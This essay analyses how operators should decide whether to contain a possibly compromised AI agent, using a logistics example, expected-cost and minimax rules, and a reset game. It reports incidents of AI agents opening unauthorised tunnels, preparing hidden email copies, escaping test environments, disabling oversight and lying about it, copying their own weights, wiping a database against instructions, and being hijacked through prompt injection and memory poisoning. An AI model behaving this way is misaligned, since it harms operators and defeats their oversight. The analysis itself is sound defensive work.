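# Planning for the Worst When an AI System May Be Compromised Beyond Control

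## The decision and its two possible mistakes

People who run autonomous systems sometimes have to decide whether to shut one down before they can tell whether anything is wrong with it. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to run its logistics. The agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out by operating other software. It books freight, pays carriers and reroutes lorries. Early one morning the firewall, which screens traffic in and out of the company's network, flags a stream of connections from the agent's server to an address nobody recognises. The agent's work that night didn't require these connections. The alert could be due to a wrong setting, an intruder or the agent itself. The operations manager has about an hour to decide what to do before the day's payments go out and the lorries leave on the agent's instructions.

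*Let It Flow* (2025), the paper on Alibaba's agent model ROME, describes a real alert of this sort. The developers met urgently early one morning after the company's cloud firewall flagged a burst of violations from their training servers: attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. They at first assumed it was an ordinary security incident, either a misconfigured outbound filter or a break-in from outside. But the violations recurred over several training runs, with no clear pattern in time. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its own telemetry and the model's logs, it found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and that the agent had started the connections itself without being prompted to. In one instance, the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an outgoing connection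 that lets an external machine reach systems behind the firewall.

The team found the cause, but it needed several incidents to compare, and a manager with an hour to decide has only one incident to examine. Larger investigations take even longer. OpenAI is reviewing around 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data to establish what its agents did on other organisations' systems without an explicit request. The review will probably take months, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*.

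The manager therefore has to act as if the agent is sound or as if it is compromised, meaning that it no longer reliably acts for its operators. Before anyone knows the cause, the obvious precaution is containment, which means cutting the agent off from whatever it could use to spread or do harm.

| | The agent is sound | The agent is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| **The manager cuts it off** | False alarm: lorries stand idle and goods spoil for nothing | The harm stops, if the cut came in time |
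| **The manager leaves it running** | An ordinary working day | Missed compromise: the harm goes on and may spread |

A false alarm costs money the same day, and everyone knows which manager acted on it. The damage from a missed compromise comes later and has no obvious limit, and investigators may never trace it to the hour when somebody let the alert pass. The manager therefore has a personal reason to wait, even if waiting is worse for the company. But false alarms also do harm later, because staff who have twice dispatched a fleet by telephone for no reason will probably be slower to do it a third time.

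Governments face the same two possible mistakes on a larger scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Rules made on thin evidence may be useless or harmful, but waiting for firm evidence may leave society exposed. Which mistake to risk depends on how likely a compromise is and on the rule the decision-maker uses to weigh the two harms.

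### Three kinds of compromise

A shutdown buys time, but what the manager should do with the time depends on how the agent went wrong.

In a hijacking, an outsider takes over a running copy of the agent without changing the underlying model. The outsider doesn't need to break into anything, because agents read tickets, emails and documents as part of their work, and a language model can't reliably tell material it should process from instructions it should follow. The outsider can therefore plant instructions in that material, a technique known as prompt injection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) includes a case in which a malicious ticket in the work-tracking tool Jira tricked Cursor, an AI code editor, into sending out sensitive information. A freight order with a doctored comment field might trick the logistics agent in the same way.

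Tampering means that someone has altered the model itself, either directly in its weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) or through its training data, and every copy carries the change. Further safety training may not remove it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites experiments in which researchers trained models to produce false information in order to complete tasks, and the behaviour persisted despite safety measures. These laboratory results may not carry over to deployed systems, but they are a reason not to assume that some retraining will fix a tampered model.

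The remaining possibility is that training, without any attacker, gave the system aims its operators did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways this can happen. First, developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making the answers more correct. Second, the model may draw the wrong general lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Neither case is alarming in itself, but a more capable agent with the same sort of fault can do much more. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one example, in which OpenAI's models got out of their isolated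 environment and into another company's systems during a test of their hacking skills in July 2026.

The standard remedy in computer security is to wipe the affected machine and restore it to a known-good state, a copy or configuration that operators have grounds to trust. This works against a hijacking if the planted text does not also reach the new copy. It can do so through the long-term memory that many agents keep between sessions. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) includes an attack on ChatGPT that put data from an untrusted source into the memory store and used it to open a channel for leaking information to an outside server. If the operators restart such an agent and reload its memory, they also reload the planted text that hijacked it.

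A fresh copy of a tampered model contains the tampering. The operators would need a version from before the change, so they would have to know that the model was changed and roughly when. If the model acquired unintended aims in training, there may be no earlier version worth restoring, because even an untampered copy would have the same aims as the one they switched off. The operators would then need to retrain the model or use a different one.

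The three often look alike from outside. On 17 October 2026, in a training run at OpenAI, an agent whose task was to write a document about health and fitness priorities prepared scripts that would have added a hidden extra recipient to outgoing email. An intruder who wanted to read a company's email would set up much the same thing. According to KIberblick's *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (2026), the trouble began after the agent's working context filled up and a summary replaced it. The summary was accurate and still described the fitness document, but the agent went looking for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned. It attributed the script's absence to a "colleague" who had rebuilt the environment, and began writing a replacement. OpenAI's automated monitoring caught the case, and the scripts never ran.

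A month later OpenAI still could not give a firm cause. Its best guess, quoted by Hindustan Times from the company's 18 November disclosure, is that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist prompt injection. If that is right, training against hijacking produced behaviour that looks like hijacking, and a manager who saw those scripts on the company's mail server and restored a clean copy would have been trying to fix the wrong problem.

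### What "beyond control" means

A compromised agent may still be easy to switch off. Loss of control is a further and much worse condition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control", when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

Loss of control means that a system is outside anyone's control, so on a strict reading an agent hijacked by a criminal is compromised but not a case of loss of control, because the criminal controls it. Similarly, operators may be able to control a system with unintended aims if the safety measures around it are good enough, as Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*.

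The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control differently, as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, argue that existing systems already meet this low bar whenever they cheat on a test, and they cite a coding agent that wiped a production database against explicit instructions. They worry that using the term so loosely will lead to "crying wolf" and make people sceptical of the serious cases.

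Stix and colleagues also found that the previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which required "no clear path to regaining control", left unclear whether a situation counted if recovery was possible but ruinously expensive. The 2026 wording makes clear that it does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of research aims, keeps the older phrase.

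For someone who has to act, it is more useful to treat "beyond control" as a matter of degree, and to ask who could still stop the system:

- **The operator can stop it.** The manager revokes the logistics agent's passwords, cuts its network connection or switches off its server, and it stops.
- **The operator can stop it only with outside help.** The agent has set up processes on rented servers, or holds working logins at carriers and banks. The company now depends on a cloud provider, its business partners or the police, some of them abroad and none of them on its timetable.
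- **Nobody can stop it.** Copies run in more places than anyone can find or shut down, or the system can defeat every attempt.

The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers the last of these, and the middle one only when outside help is extremely costly. Most cases a company will face fall short of that definition.

Stopping the agent and stopping the harm are also separate tasks. Stix and colleagues use "persistence" for the difficulty of interrupting a harm, which involves both keeping the system from taking further unintended actions and halting the process it has already started. The manager can switch off the agent in a minute, but that won't reverse a payment that has cleared or remove a malicious program that a carrier has already installed.

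There is dispute over how close present systems are to the far end. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that they showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies and called loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points that way but has serious weaknesses. They state explicitly that this is not a probability. Their evidence covers systems available up to mid-2025, and the February judgment came before the summer 2026 incidents at OpenAI, so neither assessment should reassure anyone much about the agents of late 2026.

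### How this differs from an ordinary malfunction

Engineers have long experience of shutting down equipment that may be faulty, but Barrett and colleagues explain why only part of that experience applies to AI systems. Traditional hazard analysis works best when an accident traces back to a broken component in a system that behaves predictably and does not learn. An AI system may do exactly what its training taught it and still create a hazard, so a search for a broken part can find nothing.

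The evidence may also be unreliable because a compromised agent, unlike a jammed conveyor, can misreport its own state. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a laboratory study in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism, then made false statements about what they had done when researchers confronted them. The instruction was extreme, so the study does not show how often this happens in normal use. But it does show that the manager cannot rely on the simplest test, asking the agent, because a compromised agent may say that nothing is wrong, just as a sound one would. Logs that the agent can write to are unreliable for the same reason. The Alibaba team could check the model's logs against a separate firewall record, which probably helped a lot. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a clean result on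 a trial task is only weak evidence that the agent is sound.

An AI system also differs from a broken machine in that it may have copies elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied what it had been led to treat as its own code and weights to new servers. This was far from escape, because the models under review could not reliably get through steps such as the identity checks that cloud providers require. Still, an operator who has switched off one server cannot assume that the incident is over. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that a hostile system might leave dormant copies on other devices, and that operators who lift containment before removing the threat will have to start again.

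Delay can also make a compromised agent harder to deal with. An extra hour spent inspecting a leaking pipe only allows another hour of leakage, but an agent acting against its operators can use that hour to collect passwords, spread, or alter records. Uuk and colleagues similarly describe a system that actively resists correction as qualitatively harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. Gruetzemacher adds that some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions.

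However, delay does not always favour the system. The repeated violations allowed Alibaba's developers to find the cause, and if the logistics alert comes from a wrong setting, an hour of checking does no harm. Waiting provides information, but the harm it risks depends on whether the system is compromised, which is what the manager is trying to find out.

### Reversible and irreversible measures

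The manager has more options than the two considered so far, cutting the agent off and leaving it alone. These options differ most in whether they can be undone. The company can block the agent's outgoing connections, suspend its authority to pay, or pause it with its memory intact, and reverse any of these within hours, but it can't reverse wiping the servers, deleting the only copy of a model it trained itself, or publicly accusing a supplier of an attack.

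If the alarm was false, an irreversible measure such as a wipe has destroyed a sound agent, while a reversible one would have lost only a morning's work. A wipe also destroys the memory and logs that investigators need for attribution (establishing who or what caused the incident). Unless a copy of those records is safe elsewhere, the company may be unable to tell a hijacking from a fault in the model, and so may not know whether the replacement is any better.

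Gruetzemacher builds a similar distinction into a plan for far larger emergencies. For accidents, such as many automated systems interacting too fast for human oversight, he recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic interventions prepared in advance and designed for quick reset, like trading halts on a stock exchange or the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. For a system that deliberately works to undermine human control, he recommends escalating in steps that people authorise one at a time, up to and including shutting down power supplies. This is sensible, since breaking the connections ends an accident but an adversary adapts. However, the manager with the unexplained alert does not know whether the cause is an accident or an adversary, and Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his scope. In that first hour, this uncertainty favours measures that do some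 good in either case and can be quickly reset. At the logistics company, that means removing the agent's network access and payment authority while dispatchers ring the carriers.

Switching the agent off also stops being reversible if it stays off long enough. After one morning the company has to apologise for some late deliveries, but after a fortnight its customers have signed with someone else, and switching the agent back on does not bring them back.

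## How different decision rules choose, with a worked example

Suppose the logistics company is a large one, and its manager can put a rough price on each response to the unexplained alert. These invented figures give the cost in millions of dollars:

| Response | If the agent is sound | If it is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 500 |
| Restrict and investigate | 4 | 80 |
| Shut down and rebuild | 50 | 55 |

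To restrict the agent, the company removes its network access and payment authority while dispatchers phone the carriers. This costs 4 in overtime and late deliveries. If the agent is compromised, the total cost is 80, because a restricted agent can still do some harm and the company eventually has to rebuild it. Shutting the agent down immediately costs 50 in lost business and rebuilding, plus 5 for harm already done if the agent was compromised.

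The manager's best choice depends on the decision rule. If the company wants the lowest expected cost, any of the three options can be right, depending on how likely a compromise is. If it considers only the worst possible outcome, it shuts the agent down. If it wants to limit how much it could regret the choice, it restricts the agent.

### Thresholds from expected cost

The expected cost of a response is the average of its two costs, weighted by how likely each is. If p is the probability that the agent is compromised, then:

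- continuing costs 500p
- restricting costs 4(1 − p) + 80p, which is 4 + 76p
- shutting down costs 50(1 − p) + 55p, which is 50 + 5p

When p is close to zero, continuing has the lowest expected cost, but that cost rises quickly with p. It equals the expected cost of restricting when 500p = 4 + 76p, which gives p = 4/424, or 0.94%. Above that, restricting has the lowest expected cost until 4 + 76p = 50 + 5p, which gives p = 46/71, or 64.8%. Above 64.8%, shutting down has the lowest expected cost. Each of these figures is a threshold probability, above which a measure has a lower expected cost than the next milder one.

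The lower threshold is under 1% because restricting a sound agent wastes only 4, while restricting a compromised one saves 420. The company would break even with 105 false alarms for every compromise it caught.

The band between the thresholds is wide, so the manager doesn't need a precise estimate of the probability. A colleague who puts it at 5% and another who puts it at 50% should both restrict the agent. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recommends similar reasoning to regulators, which he calls breakeven analysis. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the regulator should go ahead without knowing where in that range they fall.

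The mild option, restricting the agent, gives the company a way to act on suspicions that it would otherwise have good reason to tolerate. If the company could only leave the agent running or shut it down, it would compare 500p with 50 + 5p, and shutting it down would be better only if p exceeded 10.1%. A manager who suspected a compromise with 8% probability would therefore be right to leave the agent running, at an expected cost of 40. Restricting the agent would reduce that expected cost to about 10.

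The figures count every dollar alike. If a $500 million loss would bankrupt the company, the manager should treat it as more than ten times as bad as a $50 million loss, and the lower threshold falls further.

### Alarms and clean checks

Suppose that about one in fifty past cases of this kind of odd traffic came from a compromised agent, so the manager starts with a 2% probability of compromise. At that probability, restricting the agent already has a lower expected cost than continuing, 5.5 against 10. But the company also has a quick diagnostic check, which raises an alarm for 90% of compromised agents and 5% of sound ones.

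Bayes' rule gives the probability that the agent is compromised once the result of the check is known. In 1,000 such mornings, the agent is compromised on 20 and sound on 980. The check raises an alarm on 18 of the 20 and on 49 of the 980. Of these 67 alarms, 18 are real, so the probability after an alarm is 26.9%. The check comes back clean on the other 933 mornings, and the agent is compromised on 2 of them, so the probability after a clean result is 0.21%.

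| | Probability of compromise | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 2% | Restrict |
| After an alarm | 26.9% | Restrict |
| After a clean check | 0.21% | Continue |

Nearly three in four alarms are false, even though the check catches 90% of compromises, because sound agents are so much more common than compromised ones. People often mistake the 90% for the chance that an alarm is right. After an alarm, the chance that the agent is compromised is 26.9%. The expected loss is then 134 from continuing, 51 from shutting down and 24 from restricting, so the manager should restrict the agent even though it is probably fine.

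A second alarm would change the answer if it were independent of the first. An alarm is 18 times as likely from a compromised agent as from a sound one (90% against 5%), so each independent alarm multiplies the odds by 18. The odds that the agent is compromised are 1 to 49 before the check, 18 to 49 after one alarm, and 324 to 49 after two. The last figure is a probability of 86.9%, which is high enough to shut down. But repeated alarms are often not independent. If a wrong setting caused the first alarm, it will cause the second too, and the manager will have learned nothing. Evidence from a separate source, such as the firewall record in the Alibaba case, is more informative.

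All this assumes that a compromised agent doesn't know it is being examined. Suppose it can recognise the check and behave well, so that detection falls to 30%. Over the 1,000 mornings, the check now misses 14 compromises instead of 2. After a clean result, the probability of compromise is 14/945, or 1.48%. That is lower than the 2% before the check but still above the threshold of 0.94%, so the company should keep the agent restricted. After an alarm, the probability is 6/55, or 10.9%, and the company should also restrict the agent.

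With 30% detection, the check is therefore useless for this decision, since the manager does the same thing whatever it shows. With 90% detection, it cut the expected cost from 5.5 to 2.6, because the company could safely go back to normal on most mornings. A check that catches fewer than about 56% of compromises can't justify letting the agent run.

The company may not know its own detection rate. It can measure how often the check finds compromises that somebody planted or later discovered, but not how often it finds the best-hidden ones. Running the same check ten times doesn't help much if an agent that evades it once will evade it every time. An operator in that position may do better to reset the system at fixed intervals, whether or not anything looks wrong.

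### Measures that may fail

So far, the example has assumed that restriction and shutdown always work. But a compromised agent may have copied passwords or started processes on other machines before anyone intervened. Suppose each measure fails half the time against a compromised agent, and that when it fails, the company pays for the measure and still suffers the full harm of 500.

If restricting a compromised agent works only half the time, it costs 80 when it works and 504 when it fails, an average of 292. The expected cost of restricting becomes 4 + 288p, which equals 500p at p = 4/212, or about 1.9%. The threshold has doubled because restricting still costs 4 but prevents half as much harm on average. If it worked one time in ten, the threshold would be about 9.4%.

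Shutting down is affected more. Against a compromised agent it now costs an average of 302.5, which is worse than restricting, so the company should not choose it at any probability of compromise. Its high cost was justified only because it was more effective. If restriction failed half the time but shutdown still worked reliably, the company should shut down at any probability above 16.3%, and a single alarm, which puts the probability at 26.9%, would be enough. Before choosing shutdown, the manager therefore needs to know whether it would stop something that restriction would miss.

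The measures are most likely to work at the start, because a compromised agent can use any delay to spread. This counts against waiting for better evidence, even though the higher threshold, taken alone, seems to favor waiting when the measures might not work.

Two managers both see the alarm, which puts the probability of compromise at 26.9%. One restricts the agent at once, while restriction still works, for an expected loss of 24. The other waits until an investigation is conclusive, by which time the measures fail half the time. Waiting loses nothing if the agent is sound and an average of 292 if it is compromised, for an expected loss of 78. That is more than three times the first manager's expected loss, even though the second manager knows the truth before acting. Even at the original 2% probability, before any alarm, restricting at once has a slightly lower expected loss than waiting,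 at 5.5 against 5.8.

So the threshold for acting is lowest early on, when there is the least evidence. This is uncomfortable for anyone who has to explain the decision afterwards, but it is right for a measure that does as little harm as restriction.

### What waiting is worth

With the same figures, waiting is sometimes the better choice. Suppose the measures will still work in an hour, and that by then the manager will know whether the agent is compromised. If the agent is sound, waiting costs nothing. If it is compromised, the company shuts it down for 55 and also bears D, the extra harm the agent did during the hour. The expected cost of waiting is p(55 + D), which is lower than that of restricting at once if D is less than 21 + 4/p.

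At a probability of 2%, waiting is therefore worthwhile if the hour's extra harm would be below about $221 million. After an alarm, when the probability is 26.9%, the limit drops to about $36 million. If the agent could do all its damage within the hour, the manager would learn the truth too late to use it. D would then be 445, the cost of waiting would be 500p, the same as the cost of continuing, and the threshold would return to 0.94%.

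D includes only harm that the company can't undo, such as a payment that has cleared. If the agent misroutes some lorries, that doesn't count, because the dispatchers can turn them round once they know.

Sunstein's general argument for delay is that people may eventually learn enough to put probabilities on things they could only guess at before. He cites the US government's guidance on regulatory analysis, in force until 2023, which told agencies to consider deferring a decision when they lacked data, but added that delay has costs too. He notes that those costs are hard to estimate because of the same lack of information that makes delay attractive.

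The company can partly work around this problem by finding out what the agent can reach, even if it has no idea how likely a compromise is. If the agent can pay out at most $20 million an hour and can't install anything on other companies' machines, D is probably small, and the manager can reasonably take an hour to investigate even after an alarm. Without such limits, it makes sense to restrict the agent before investigating, which costs 4 but prevents most of the harm in the meantime.

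### When nobody can give a probability

The manager may have no grounds for saying 2%, or any other figure. Economists call it Knightian uncertainty when people can list the possible outcomes but can't put probabilities on them. In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, Farber (2022) gives runaway AI as an example of a catastrophe that may have no precedent for estimating its likelihood. Farber warns that leaving such outcomes out of a cost-benefit analysis could badly distort it.

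An old suggestion is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. If the manager lists two, "sound" and "compromised", the probability of compromise is 50%, and the company restricts the agent. But the manager could equally list four: sound, hijacked, tampered with, or left with unintended aims by its training. The probability of compromise is then 75%, and the company shuts the agent down. The decision changes only because the manager divided the possibilities differently, which supports Sunstein's view that the principle is "essentially arbitrary".

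The minimax rule uses no probabilities. The manager compares the worst outcome of each response, which is a loss of 500 for continuing, 80 for restricting and 55 for shutting down, and shuts the agent down because 55 is the smallest. This guarantees that the company will lose no more than 55, whatever the truth about the agent. Writers who count gains instead of losses call the same rule maximin. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) quotes a 1950 passage in which the statistician Abraham Wald considered the rule reasonable when no prior distribution exists or the experimenter doesn't know it.

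Leonard Savage, another statistician, suggested minimising regret instead. Regret is the difference between what a choice cost and what the best choice would have cost, given how things turned out. If the agent is sound, the best choice was to continue, at 0. If it is compromised, the best choice was to shut down, at 55. Subtracting these from the original costs gives:

| Response | Regret if sound | Regret if compromised | Greatest regret |
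|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 445 | 445 |
| Restrict and investigate | 4 | 25 | 25 |
| Shut down and rebuild | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Under the minimax regret rule, the manager restricts the agent because that choice can't turn out more than 25 worse than the best one. The rule counts a false alarm as a loss, which minimax does only if the false alarm is the worst case.

This difference led to a dispute about which rule counts as precautionary. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, Chisholm and Clarke (1993) preferred minimax regret because it gives some weight to benefits forgone. Hansson (1997) replied that precaution means avoiding the worst case. In his example, a lake is dying, and adding iron acetate might save it, might fail, or might be unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway. The chemical also does some harm to animals that drink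 the water. Minimax regret favours treating the lake. Maximin favours leaving it alone, because the worst outcome is that the lake dies despite the treatment and the animals are harmed as well.

Something similar happens to the logistics company once its measures can fail. The worst outcome of continuing is still 500, but the worst outcome of restricting is now 504, and of shutting down 550. A manager who follows minimax therefore leaves a possibly compromised agent running, because trying to stop it could make the worst case slightly more expensive. Minimax regret does better if the two measures succeed or fail together, because the manager then still restricts the agent. But if one might fail where the other would have worked, the greatest regrets are 445 for continuing, 449 for restricting and 470 for shutting down, so the manager again leaves the agent running.

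Both rules go wrong because they give a remote possibility as much weight as a likely one. Harsanyi (1975) made this objection to maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*. In his example, someone in New York must choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The plane might crash, so the worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death. Under maximin the person must therefore stay in New York, however safe the flight and however good the job. Harsanyi thought it irrational to let behaviour depend wholly on an unlikely event, no matter how unlikely. The logistics company has the same problem. If the chance of compromise were one in a million, continuing would have an expected cost of $500, but under minimax the manager would still spend $50 million to avoid it.

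Defenders of the rule can answer that Harsanyi's traveller knows the flight is safe, whereas the rule is meant for people who lack such knowledge. Sunstein gives this reply to critics who say that maximin requires infinite aversion to risk. Some economists, including Milton Friedman, reject the reply because they think we can always treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event, and infer those probabilities from their choices. On this view, a manager who leaves the agent running has in effect put the chance of compromise below 0.94%. Sunstein points out that one could also infer probabilities from the behaviour of his two Labradors, and that this doesn't make them a sound basis for action. He seems right, because a probability inferred from the manager's choice can't help the manager make that choice.

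Sunstein concedes that total ignorance is rare. The manager probably can't defend a figure of 2% but may be able to defend a range, and Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is designed for this situation. They start from an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, in which one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People who can win $100 by naming the colour of a ball drawn from an urn don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer the urn with the known mixture. No single probability can explain this, because red and black in the unknown urn would both need a probability below one half. Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that people consider a set of probabilities and judge each bet by the least favourable one.

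They then prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions must choose as if following this rule. Most of the conditions are standard, such as consistent ranking. The distinctive one is uncertainty aversion, meaning that a mixture of two equally good gambles is at least as good as either, because mixing them hedges. The theorem shows that someone who dislikes uncertainty can still choose consistently, not that a rational person has to dislike it.

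The rule is simple for the logistics company to apply because all three responses cost more if the agent is compromised, so the least favourable probability is always the highest in the range. If the manager thinks the chance lies between 1% and 30%, the expected costs at 30% are 150 for continuing, 27 for restricting and 51.5 for shutting down, and the company restricts. If the manager can't rule out anything up to 100%, the company shuts down, as under Wald's rule. The people in the operations room can therefore concentrate on whether anyone can rule out a probability above 65%. The rule also allows Harsanyi's traveller to fly to a good enough job, since the range for the probability of a crash stops at one in a hundred thousand.

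The rule is based on a dislike of unknown probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) instead favors risk-avoidance as the basis for principles that give special attention to the worst case.

### The precautionary principle and its critics

In public policy, worst-case reasoning is usually called the precautionary principle, which has many versions of varying strength. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A manager could accept this version and still not know which action to take.

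The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), defends a more definite version that uses maximin under conditions adapted from John Rawls. As Sunstein and the encyclopedia describe them, the decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities and care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious choice guarantees, and the choices they reject must have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic. In his example, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely the bullet is, the extra $50 isn't worth the risk.

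Given these conditions, Gardiner's argument supports restricting the agent but not shutting it down, even though plain minimax would favor shutdown. Restricting the agent instead of letting it continue means giving up 4 to avoid a possible loss of 500, and a large company may well care little about 4. Shutting it down instead of restricting it means giving up another 46 to reduce the worst-case loss from 80 to 55. The company cares about 46, and a loss of 80 is unpleasant but acceptable.

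Sunstein objects that under such conditions the principle risks being trivial, because people obviously should remove a danger of catastrophe if they can do so for almost nothing, and real disputes are about precautions that cost a lot. A defender can reply that the hard part is finding out whether the conditions hold. Gardiner makes this point about climate change, where he thinks people disagree about whether the conditions hold and not about the principle. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that Gardiner's principle captures our intuitions about precaution, and argues that a handful of different practices from navigation capture them better.

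Sunstein's better-known criticism is of stronger versions of the precautionary principle. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he describes these as requiring regulation even when nobody can show that an activity is likely to do significant harm. He explains in *The Paralyzing Principle* that there are risks "on all sides", so a principle that forbids every risky step forbids both regulating and not regulating. Cutting off the logistics agent is also risky, because some of the lorries may be carrying medicines, and tired dispatchers working by telephone may send them to the wrong places.

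The encyclopedia replies that this objection applies to a version few people hold. Most versions cover only severe harms, and the harms of acting and not acting are seldom equal. In the company's case, they are 4 on one side and hundreds on the other. But how well this reply works depends on the system. If the agent were balancing a national power grid, a sudden shutdown could kill people, and the operators couldn't decide what to do just by trying to avoid the worst case. They would have to compare the danger of shutting the agent down with the danger of leaving it running.

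Sunstein does support precautions against catastrophic outcomes, partly because politicians put off measures whose burdens come now and whose benefits come much later (*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, 2006). The manager who would rather not answer for a false alarm has a similar motive. By 2024 Sunstein was advising people to ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by guarding against it. Someone with no idea of the probability can still answer both questions from the company's table.

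A more formal objection comes from the philosopher Martin Peterson, whose results Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, extends to cases where people can't compare all the probabilities or values involved. Suppose a rule rejects whichever option is more likely to end in catastrophe, and rules out neither if they are equally likely to. If two ways of restricting the agent carry the same chance of catastrophe, but one is more likely to keep the lorries moving, the company should pick that one, yet the rule allows either. Letting ordinary losses break the tie would fix this, and Stewart allows that a defender might drop this part of the rule. But he proves a conflict for a second version without it, so anyone who gives avoiding catastrophe absolute priority will have to give up some other plausible principle of choice.

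### When the assumed loss is enormous

This result depends heavily on the estimated loss of $500 million. Suppose someone argues that a compromised agent might spread far beyond the company and cause a loss of $4 trillion. The threshold probability of compromise for restricting the agent is 4 / (loss − 76), with the amounts in millions of dollars, so it falls to about one in a million. After an unexplained alert, hardly anyone could claim to be that sure the agent wasn't compromised. A larger loss lowers the threshold further, until any suspicion at all is enough to justify restricting the agent.

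The same assumption can justify shutting down. If restriction fails against just 1% of compromised agents, each failure causes the full $4 trillion loss, and shutdown always works, then the company should choose shutdown whenever the probability of compromise exceeds roughly 0.11%.

The arithmetic is correct, and *Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020) accepts that some outcomes are so bad that eliminating them can be worthwhile on ordinary cost-benefit grounds even when they are highly improbable. But the conclusion now depends almost entirely on two numbers that nobody has measured. If the true chance is one in a billion instead of one in a million, the case for acting disappears, and nobody could use incident records to tell which is right.

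Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic is meant to exclude invented ones. Sunstein notes that this indirectly reintroduces probability, since calling an outcome unrealistic is a claim about how likely it is. The requirement is still useful, because anyone who proposes the $4 trillion loss should have to explain how this agent could cause it with the passwords and connections it has.

The possible benefits of leaving the agent running can also be enormous. Sunstein calls very large benefits of low or unknown probability "miracles" and describes them as a mirror image of worst cases. Someone could claim, for example, that the agent will help to prevent a famine. If a speculative catastrophe is enough reason to stop the agent, this claim should be enough reason to keep it running, so the manager has to weigh one guess against another.

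Planning for the worst can also exhaust a budget. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and as many lesser dangers whose probabilities it knows, some as high as 90%. If it spends heavily to remove even one of the possible catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the dangers that are almost certain to occur. The logistics company would soon face the same problem. Restricting the agent every morning, at $4 million each time, would cost nearly $1.5 billion a year, three times the original estimate of the harm.

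At a threshold of one in a million, checks stop mattering too. A clean result could bring the manager's 2% down that far only if the check missed fewer than one compromise in about 21,000. No plausible check is that good, so the company could never let the agent run normally again, whatever the checks found. If the managers believe the loss could be that large, they should have acted on it before they gave the agent its passwords. They can still limit what it can pay, reach and install, which reduces the possible loss and raises the threshold to a level where evidence can change the decision.

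## Resetting a system when a takeover leaves no trace

So far the manager has had an alert to respond to, but a careful intruder may not set one off. Without an alert, the company can still reset the agent routinely by wiping its servers and memory, changing its passwords and restoring it to a known-good state. A reset ends an intruder's control but is wasted effort if nobody had taken over, so the company has to decide how often it is worth doing.

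Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) modelled this decision as a game in *FlipIt*. Three of the four researchers worked at RSA Laboratories, part of a security company that had itself been breached, reportedly by attackers seeking the secrets of organisations that used RSA's login tokens.

### The game

A defender and an attacker both want to control one resource, such as a password, a server or a whole network. Each can press their own button at any time, for a fixed cost, and whoever pressed last has control. Neither can see the other's presses, so players learn who held the resource only by pressing, and a player who already had control gains nothing for the cost. In the logistics company's case, the defender's press is a reset and the attacker's is a break-in.

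Each player's payoff is the share of time it has control, minus its spending on moves. The game measures costs in time, so a reset that costs the company the value of half a day of the agent's work has a cost k of 0.5 days.

In the simplest version both players move periodically, at fixed intervals from a random starting point. Suppose the company resets the agent d times a day and the attacker breaks in a times a day, with d at least as large as a. Each interval between resets then contains at most one attack, and the probability that it contains one is a/d. The attack is equally likely to come at any point in the interval, so the attacker keeps control for half of it on average. Overall, the attacker has control for a/(2d) of the time. Resets cost kd per day, which makes the defender's payoff:

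1 − a/(2d) − kd

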